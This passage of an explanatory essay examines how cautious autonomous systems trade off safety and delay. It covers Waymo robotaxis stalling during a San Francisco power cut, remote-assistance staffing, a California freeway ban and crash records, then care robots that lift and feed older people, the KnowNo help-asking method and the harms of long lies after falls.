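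Waymo responded by reducing how often its cars request confirmation. It said it had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution" and that they no longer suited the size of its fleet. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for firefighters and police.

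Giving the cars information about power cuts is a better remedy than simply making them less cautious. A dark traffic light could mean a broken lamp, a sensor fault or a power cut, and information about the power cut reduces the car's uncertainty. The evidence that the checks were unnecessary is weaker, because Waymo's account doesn't separate the junctions that cars crossed alone from those where a person gave approval, and it gives no figures for close calls.

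### A thousand cars with the same question

The power cut caused the same kind of surge in requests as the storm in the earlier staffing example. To see how such a surge turns into a queue, suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each request takes a helper one minute.

On an ordinary day, each car asks once in 10 hours. That makes 100 requests, or 100 minutes of work, per hour, so about two helpers are busy on average. The company needs a few spare helpers because requests sometimes bunch up by chance. If the cars ask independently, six helpers can deal with requests immediately about 99.8% of the time.

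When the power fails, each car requests help once every 10 minutes. The company then receives 100 requests a minute and needs about 100 helpers. The spare staff make almost no difference, because they were meant to cover requests that happened to coincide.

If the company has fewer than 100 helpers, the queue grows until enough cars have stopped, because a waiting car makes no new requests. Suppose that each car drives for nine minutes after an answer and then asks again. The fleet settles into this pattern:

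| Helpers on duty | Cars driving | Cars getting help | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 100 | 0 | none |
| 70 | 630 | 70 | 300 | 4 minutes |
| 35 | 315 | 35 | 650 | 19 minutes |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 90 minutes |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 980 | 8 hours |

These numbers are invented and leave out some complications. Requests wouldn't be evenly spaced, so some cars would have to wait even with 100 helpers. Waiting cars also block each other, as some robotaxis did in the power cut, according to a commentary from CIS, a centre at Stanford University. Clearing such a jam may require freeing the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

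The company could hire 100 helpers, but nearly all of them would be idle for years between power cuts. It would be cheaper to have one person confirm that a district has lost power and apply that answer to every car there, which seems to be roughly how Waymo's outage updates work. Designers can also choose where a car waits. A car can wait 19 minutes without doing much harm if it crosses the junction slowly and parks beyond it instead of stopping in the middle.

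The theory of asking for help leaves out this problem because it assumes that mentors answer at once. A pessimistic car could still handle the delay well if its world-models predicted it, because waiting in a junction would then have a bad worst case. But if those models were learned from ordinary days, when answers took seconds, they would be unlikely to predict a long wait.

### What remote staff can do

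Two months after the power cut, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one worker for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. If all 3,000 cars requested help as often as those in the worked example, Waymo would need 300 workers.

The figures came out after US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. According to their replies, the powers of these staff differ between companies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, said its staff can only give information or advice. If nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

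Waymo's reply to Markey describes a similar arrangement. Its workers do simple tasks, such as checking whether a car is clean, and harder ones, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car may reject their suggestions. Workers can't steer the car, although specially trained staff have a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at about 3 km/h. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla's remote staff can, as a last resort, drive a car themselves at up to 16 km/h.

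Waymo's remote workers have less power than the mentor in the theory, whose answer the agent carries out. Waymo's arrangement should be safer if either the worker or the car can catch the other's mistakes, but this doesn't always work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information, the car's software failed to reject it, and the car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

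All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo considers the raw number uninformative, because its cars resolve most questions themselves before a worker answers. It also reported that continuous improvements had materially reduced requests per mile. Under Plaut and colleagues' theorem, an agent that learns from its mentor should ask for help less often over time, but the same decline could equally come from engineers rewriting the software. Without the figures, outsiders can't check how fast the rate is falling or work out how many workers a fleet would need in an emergency.

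### Emergency vehicles and needless braking

A car that stops to be safe may shift the danger to someone else. During the power cut, fire engines and buses got stuck behind stationary Waymo cars, according to a city supervisor in Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco listed three times driverless cars had directly affected the fire department's response, and warned that its records could not give a complete picture. A Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

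People who needed Waymo's help also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo explained at a hearing in March 2026 that the surge of requests from its cars had delayed answers on the hotline too. City officials and the company agreed that they were relying too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

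Before this power cut, the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) had argued that eye contact, simple gestures and conversation at the scene are much faster than the substitutes driverless cars offer. A firefighter can wave a human driver out of the way in seconds, but may have to telephone a company to move an empty car.

Three recorded events are few for a fleet of this size, and none of these sources links a death or injury to the delays. But a few minutes can matter a great deal to someone in a burning building. A pessimistic car would include that person in its worst case only if its reward counted harm to people it can't see. If its designers scored only collisions and passenger comfort, stopping in front of a fire station would score well even in the worst case.

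False alarms from a detector of unfamiliar objects can cause injuries as well as delays, because a car that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind. Research cited in Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash found that attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to hazards they expect. Suppose a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h brakes hard for a plastic bag, and another car is following one second, or about 14 metres, behind. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and both cars brake equally hard, that driver needs a gap of 21 metres and hits the driverless car. The driver was following too closely, but the driverless car would have avoided the crash if it had recognised the bag.

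### The California freeway ban

In November 2026, Waymo's cars got into trouble for driving where they shouldn't have. Three drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Highway 280, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

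California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the events near the Route 101 closure had involved no injuries or collisions.

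Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide while it evaluated its performance. Until then, it had allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had now halted Waymo's freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026.

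The imagined car at the barrier faced much the same choice as these three cars, and several explanations fit what they did. If they did not detect the closure, a more pessimistic decision rule would not have helped, because their software predicted nothing bad. If they detected it but their software calculated that the way through was probably clear, pessimism might have kept them out. They might also have had no good alternative, since stopping suddenly in fast traffic can kill people too. The remedies for these problems are, in order, better perception, a more cautious rule and a better fallback.

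Cars in one fleet run much the same software, so it is unsurprising that three made the same mistake in the same place. Their mistakes can have a common cause, as their requests for help did in the power cut. If each car independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making such a mistake, the chance that three given cars would all make it would be one in a billion. But if the mistake comes from shared software, the second and third cars are likely to repeat it unless someone sends them a warning.

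The department's decision looks more like pessimism than anything the cars did. Nobody had been hurt at the closure, but a car among road workers could plausibly kill someone, and the department acted on that possibility. The ban is broader than that risk requires, because it covers every freeway in the state, even those without construction. It may also push some trips onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians.

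The ban and the power cut together show the limits of controlling caution with a single setting. Waymo's cars were too cautious at dark traffic lights and not cautious enough at construction closures. Raising β, the degree of pessimism in Cohen and Hutter's agent, might keep a car out of closures but would also make it stop at more junctions, and lowering it would do the reverse. The cars needed better information about each kind of situation, such as live maps of power cuts and roadworks.

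### Waymo's crash record

Even so, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. In its reply to Markey, the company reported that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. A later analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covers more than 270 million miles to June 2026 and found that the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The percentages measure different kinds of crash, so the lower one doesn't mean that the cars became less safe.

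Both figures compare crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers in the same areas have four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 over 270 million miles. If Waymo's cars had 194 over the same distance, that would be 82% fewer.

The human rate is harder to establish because analysts have to estimate it from crash records and traffic counts, and people don't report every minor crash. It also has to come from similar roads, because a mile through a busy city centre involves more risk than a mile through a quiet suburb. Using drivers in the same areas helps, though it can't remove every difference in route, weather or time of day. But these errors would have to be very large to explain all of an 82% gap.

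The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from caution, because Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many other ways. Waymo gives other reasons for its record. Its cars don't get distracted, tired or drunk, they keep to the speed limit, and they have sensors on every side. A less cautious car with the same advantages might have nearly as good a record or a much worse one, and no comparison with human drivers could show which.

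Crashes per mile also leave out much of the harm that too much caution can do. Waymo's crash rate includes a crash in which someone runs into the back of a car that brakes for a plastic bag, but it doesn't include a patient's death after a stationary car delays the ambulance. A stalled car covers no distance and rarely hits anything, so an evening like the one in San Francisco barely changes the rate.

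The record is also too short to reveal much about the rarest disasters, which pessimism is mainly meant to guard against. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles. At that rate, 270 million miles would involve about three deaths. The national average isn't a fair benchmark, because it includes many roads that Waymo doesn't use, but it shows how few deaths there are to compare. One or two more or fewer could easily occur by chance and would change the result substantially. Cruise's record before October 2023 had a similar gap, because five million miles without a pedestrian injury had given the company no evidence about how its cars would behave after one.

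A company could measure the effect of a single cautious rule by switching it on in a random half of its cars and comparing them with the rest. It would have to count delays to other road users as well as crashes, and run the two groups in different districts or on different days, because a stalled car from one group can block a car from the other. Waymo drives enough miles to test rules about ordinary driving quickly, such as how much room to give a cyclist, but a trial of confirmation checks at dark traffic lights would have to wait for the next big power cut.

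## What caution means in the care of older people

Nobody can yet compile a safety record like Waymo's for care robots, because most robots that lift people are still prototypes or on trial. Stopping is also a less reliable precaution for a care robot than for a car. A car can often pull over without hurting anyone, but a person who needs lifting, turning or feeding comes to harm if the robot does nothing for long enough.

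### What care robots do in late 2026

Lifting is probably the hardest job. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports the first transfer from bed to wheelchair that a humanoid robot has completed without human intervention. The robot, AIREC, lifted a medical mannequin that was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg. AIREC had learned the task in simulation. It then replayed a recorded movement in a replica bedroom, without adjusting it to what its sensors detected, and the same movement sometimes worked and sometimes failed. AIREC can carry about 35 kg at most. To hold a 50 kg person, each shoulder motor would need to supply about 375 newton-metres of torque, but AIREC's motors each supply 220.

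Japanese robots lifted real people between 2006 and 2015, but a carer had to help with steps such as lifting the legs. *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], August 2026) describes a two-armed robot that moved an adult from a bed to a chair at a care community. Its maker gives a limit of 90 kg and calls it a prototype. APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026) reports that Chinese care homes are piloting similar transfer machines, and that one Shenzhen company has designed humanoids to help with washing, toileting and dressing. Miller and colleagues cite robots for repositioning someone in bed, including some that plan how to turn a person onto one side and others that copy a remote operator's demonstration of helping someone sit up.

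Feeding robots are more developed. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) tested a new utensil with disabled residents of a care home, using Obi, a tabletop feeding arm already on sale. *FEAST* (2025) presents a mealtime robot that people can adapt to their needs at home. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), two people tried that robot at home for five days, and in another study 11 older adults controlled an Obi by speech.

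Robots that don't touch anyone are the easiest to deploy. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot, on trial in a New Hampshire flat, that reminds a man with dementia to eat, drink and exercise. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes robots at a Shenzhen nursing home that recite poetry, play chess and lead tai chi. In Japan, a care-home operator has been testing humanoid robots since July 2026, according to APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), a company press release.

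### Lift, wait or call

None of these machines could be trusted to help the woman who slid from her chair and asked the robot to lift her. Suppose a future robot could. It can lift her, wait for the carer who comes in the morning, call a carer who arrives in half an hour, or call an ambulance. It estimates a 90% chance that she is unhurt and a 10% chance that she has a broken hip. The harm scores below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the harm from a lift that badly worsens a fracture.

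| Option | Harm if unhurt | Harm if hip broken | Average | Worst | Worst, if time on the floor counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift her | 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait until morning | 40 | 80 | 44 | 80 | 0 |
| Call a carer | 5 | 25 | 7 | 25 | 2 |
| Call an ambulance | 12 | 18 | 12.6 | 18 | 8 |

When a woman may have broken her hip, a robot that minimises average harm calls a carer, while a pessimistic robot calls an ambulance, as long as a broken hip is among the hypotheses it considers. The pessimistic robot considers only its most probable hypotheses, adding them in order until they account for at least a share β of its belief. With β at 0.85, it would lift her, because "unhurt" alone accounts for 90% of its belief and it would therefore ignore the possibility of a broken hip.

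The last column leaves out the harm of lying on the floor and counts only the lift and the disturbance of a call. In this case, both the pessimist and the robot that averages leave her there until morning, so the mistake lies in the model and not in the decision rule. Pessimism can't correct it, and a designer who thinks of safety as avoiding harmful movements could easily make this mistake.

Miller and colleagues' simulations show how such omissions can lead to dangerous behavior. They trained a comparison policy whose transport reward measured only how close the simulated person was to the wheelchair. In some runs the policy threw the person into the air, and in one it carried them upside down by the ankles.

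Pessimism helps when a fracture is less likely. If the chance of a broken hip were 5%, the average harm would be 5 for lifting and 6 for calling a carer. A robot that minimises average harm would therefore lift, and one lift in 20 would badly injure someone. A pessimistic robot would still call a carer.

Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem can also apply to waiting, because waiting is an action. If nobody in the robot's records has lain on the floor for an hour, leaving someone there that long is as unprecedented as lifting them. The robot then has reason to avoid both, and to prefer calling for help if it has seen that done before.

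The table applies only if somebody answers. A better plan might be to call a carer first, then an ambulance if nobody responds within ten minutes. It would also limit the harm on nights when the care service is short of staff.

### What a long time on the floor does

The medical evidence supports treating waiting as a serious harm. In *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, 265 times in all. Fifty-three of those who fell were unable to get up without help at least once, and 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more.

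These 20 had about four times the odds of a serious injury as the others who fell, and 12 of them went into hospital because of a fall during the year. The comparison can't show how much damage the wait itself did, because an injury such as a broken hip can be what keeps a person on the floor. *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall* gives better evidence. Most people who can't get up have only trivial injuries from the fall, but doctors mainly find dehydration, low body temperature, infections, skin damage and pain in those who have spent a long time on the floor. According to *Challenges in the PREHOSPITAL emergency management of geriatric trauma patients*, falls account for 57% of cases of severe muscle breakdown in older people, and 69% of patients with that condition develop an acute kidney injury in hospital.

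It is harder to say how quickly the harm builds up. *Concept of the term long lie* lists studies in which a long lie starts at one hour on the floor and another in which it starts at seven. A designer would therefore have to estimate the harm of each extra minute, and a pessimistic design would be based on the worst of several estimates.

Calling for help after a fall seems to prevent a long wait on the floor. Fleming and Brayne recorded 28 falls in which a person who was alone and unable to get up used an alarm, and only one or perhaps two of these falls left the person on the floor for an hour or more. In 113 other such falls, the person had an alarm but didn't use it. A robot that called automatically could help in many of those cases, though some people had chosen not to call.

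### How a robot can calibrate its questions

The robot could also ask the woman what she wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential method for deciding when to ask. It works with robots that use a language model to plan their next step, and it uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

Suppose someone says "bring me my tablets" and there are two boxes on the table. The robot's language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps every option above a threshold. If only one is left, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

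The threshold comes from example requests for which people have already marked the right answer. For each example, the designers calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong. If there are N examples and the designers will accept a failure rate of ε, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

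(N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

With 19 examples and a failure rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 18th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For the tablets, the model might give 0.60 to the first box, 0.25 to the second and less than 0.15 to everything else. The robot would then ask for help because two options remain.

The guarantee assumes that the new request comes from the same source as the 19 examples. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The right answer falls below the threshold only if the new score lands in one of the top two places, which happens 10% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the threshold then drops and the robot asks more often. With a target of 85% on kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues found that the robot needed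 help on 67% of tasks with Google's PaLM 2 model and 86% with GPT-3.5.

A set of examples might be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, chosen to make 99% of such sets achieve the target success rate. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example task by its worst step, because the robot's early actions affect the situations it faces later.

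| Test on real robots | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Needed help | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 38% |
| Kitchen tasks, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 51% |

The robots chose the right plan about as often as guaranteed. The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not whether the arm can carry it out. The requests were frequent partly because the tests used deliberately ambiguous instructions.

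### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee is an average over all requests. If one request in 1,000 comes from someone on the floor, a robot could get every one of those wrong and still have a success rate of 99.9%. Designers could calibrate separately for falls, but they would need at least 9,999 examples of falls to guarantee a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. With fewer, the position required by the formula is past the end of the ranked list of examples, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask.

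KnowNo also counts all mistakes equally, so bringing the wrong tablets counts as one failure, just as bringing the wrong cup does. A pessimistic agent instead compares how bad the two mistakes would be.

The guarantee also requires new requests to resemble the calibration examples. A robot calibrated with one resident may lose its guarantee when it moves to another, or when the first resident's memory gets worse. The robot can also cause this problem by changing its plan, because the people around it then move differently. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that predictions calibrated on their earlier movements no longer carry the guarantee. Its method simulates people's reactions to each new plan and recalculates the predictions. That may be feasible for people walking past a robot, but it would be much harder for someone who grabs its arm during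 a lift.

Ren and colleagues assume that the description given to the language model includes every relevant object and that the person answers correctly. A hip fracture that no sensor detects is missing from the description, and a frightened woman may say she is fine when she isn't.

### Asking for help at mealtimes

Feeding is a safer task for testing such questions, since a failed attempt usually wastes only a piece of fruit. Robots could already feed people well in controlled conditions. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), one succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, but unfamiliar foods are harder.

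Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built a robot that decides whether to ask its user how to pick up each piece of food. It has six ways of using a fork and estimates the chance of success for each. It takes a pessimistic estimate for the best option and an optimistic one for the runner-up. It asks the user when the gap between the two estimates is larger than the predicted burden of a question.

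Suppose an upright fork has an estimated success rate of 0.70, give or take 0.20, and a tilted fork 0.60, give or take 0.35. The upright fork could be as bad as 0.50 and the tilted one as good as 0.95, so the gap is 0.45. If the burden of asking is 0.30 on the same scale, the robot asks. If it is 0.50, the robot doesn't ask and tries the tilted fork, which has the higher optimistic estimate. The robot therefore uses pessimistic estimates only to decide whether to ask, and chooses its action by the optimistic ones. That is reasonable for picking up a piece of banana, but it would be a bad way to choose how to lift a person.

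Nineteen people tried the robot with banana, carrot and melon. It succeeded 26% more often than a version that never asked, and the burden people reported rose 47% less than with a version that always asked. In most trials it asked about the banana and picked up the other two foods by itself. Eighteen of the 19 people were aged 19 to 31 and had no mobility limitations. The other was a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis.

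None of these care robots runs a pessimistic agent like Cohen and Hutter's. Banerjee and colleagues' robot comes closest, but it uses pessimism only to decide when to ask. Arguments for or against pessimism in care therefore rely on theory, medical evidence and experience with other machines, not on a direct trial.

### People the data represent badly

Banerjee and colleagues also measured how much questions bother people, using an online study. People with mobility limitations, together with three therapists who simulated such limitations, reported a slightly higher burden than others did (0.40 against 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers then ran the robot in simulation with burden estimates from different groups:

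| Source of the burden estimates | Foods the robot asked about | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 89 people without mobility limitations | 87% | 67% |
| 14 people with mobility limitations and 3 therapists | 33% | 34% |
| Both groups | 67% | 50% |

A robot that never asked questions succeeded 29% of the time, and one that always asked succeeded 73% of the time. Each figure comes from only three runs, and the results varied widely. Still, they suggest that a robot designed around non-disabled people would ask disabled users more questions than they want. Asking fewer questions would correct this, but it also led to more failed attempts.

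An average for disabled people can also be wrong for a particular person. The participant with multiple sclerosis reported a low burden with every version of the robot. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this person may be used to asking for help. A robot that learned from the group would have asked this person for help too rarely.

Body size is a more basic problem. AIREC's simulated policy handled people from 115 to 180 cm tall in most cases, but the smallest began with their feet resting on the robot's hand and the tallest barely fitted the compact wheelchair. The robot's 35 kg limit excludes nearly every adult. In theory, pessimism would add further refusals for people with unusual bodies, because there are fewer records of them, but no trial has measured this on these robots.

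### When the person can't be the mentor

In theory, an agent that asks for help has a mentor who gives good answers. In care, the obvious mentor is often the person being cared for, who may be unable to answer. In Fleming and Brayne's study, 13 of the 20 people who lay on the floor for an hour or more after a fall had severe cognitive impairment. After adjustment for age, sex and mobility, such impairment raised the odds of lying there that long about eightfold. One confused woman believed she had set off her alarm when she hadn't.

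Feeding robots have had a similar difficulty. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) reported that all the systems then on the market required the user to trigger each bite, which is hard for people with cognitive disabilities. Even people without such disabilities may need practice. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) recruited 18 people aged 74 to 90 from an independent living community, and 16 had no experience with autonomous robots.

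A remote worker could answer instead, but would usually need to see the person. A driverless car sends its operators pictures of a street, whereas a care robot might send pictures of someone undressed on a bathroom floor. Fleming and Brayne mention that cameras in some American care homes raise questions about privacy and dignity, but they did not measure the effects. It seems sensible to start with a voice call and turn on the camera only if the person agrees or doesn't respond. A more cautious robot would make more such calls, so its users would have less privacy.

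### Whose worst case?

Some people who fall can answer but don't want help. One woman in Fleming and Brayne's study fell on her back in the bathroom while wearing her alarm. She didn't use it "for fear of being taken into hospital", and spent a quarter of an hour shuffling to an armchair to pull herself up. Another participant was annoyed at needing help and eventually got up alone.

A pessimistic robot using the table above would have called an ambulance for both. But the burden of an ambulance call in that table is only 8. If a woman dreads hospital enough to rate that burden at 30, the worst case for calling an ambulance is 40, and the robot calls a carer instead because the worst case for that is 25. For an old person living alone, the worst plausible outcome may be losing their home. Of the 14 people in the study who had a long lie and were not yet in care, five moved into care within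 a year.

A robot can be pessimistic and still respect a competent adult's choices, if its estimates of harm come from that adult. An older woman could decide in advance whom the robot should call if she falls, for example her daughter first and an ambulance only if she stops responding. This doesn't settle what the robot should do if she seems confused after a fall and asks it not to call anyone.

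Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a study of robotic furniture, often wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. They welcomed unprompted help with routine tasks such as taking medication, or when their hands were full, but otherwise preferred to ask for help themselves. Because these preferences depended on the situation, a fixed level of caution would suit them poorly.

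### Stopping safely with someone in its arms

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for these machines. The 2014 edition provides for protective stops, which halt a robot's movement but let it resume, and requires designers to limit the risk from wrong autonomous decisions. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a final draft awaiting approval, will replace it. The draft covers service robots for personal and professional use and bases its requirements partly on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people. An earlier version, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), set no requirements for transporting people with service robots, so it may not cover part of what a lifting robot does.

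A protective stop makes sense when a robot is about to bump into someone, but it is less clearly safe halfway through a lift. AIREC halts if its balance point leaves the area that its base supports. This may keep the robot from toppling, but a real person would then hang in its arms until someone came. A lifting robot needs a fallback that lowers the person onto the nearest safe surface, and it should check that one is within reach before lifting.

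### Whether robots save staff any work

APPSO reports that carers in Japan lift patients about 40 times a day on average, and that the Chinese pilot projects relieve carers of repeated lifting. It gives no measurements of the staff time saved, which depends heavily on how often a robot hands over to a person.

Suppose a carer takes five minutes to move someone by hand. With a robot, the carer spends one minute preparing each transfer, plus ten more if the robot hands the task back and the carer has to return to finish it. Forty transfers by hand take 200 minutes. With the robot, they take 80 minutes of the carer's time if it hands back 10% of them, and 240 if it hands back 50%. On these invented figures, a robot that hands back more than 40% of transfers takes more of the carer's time than moving people by hand. KnowNo's robot needed help more often than that in the kitchen tests, though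 on instructions chosen to be unclear. A care home whose robot added to the workload might switch it off or, more dangerously, lower its caution.
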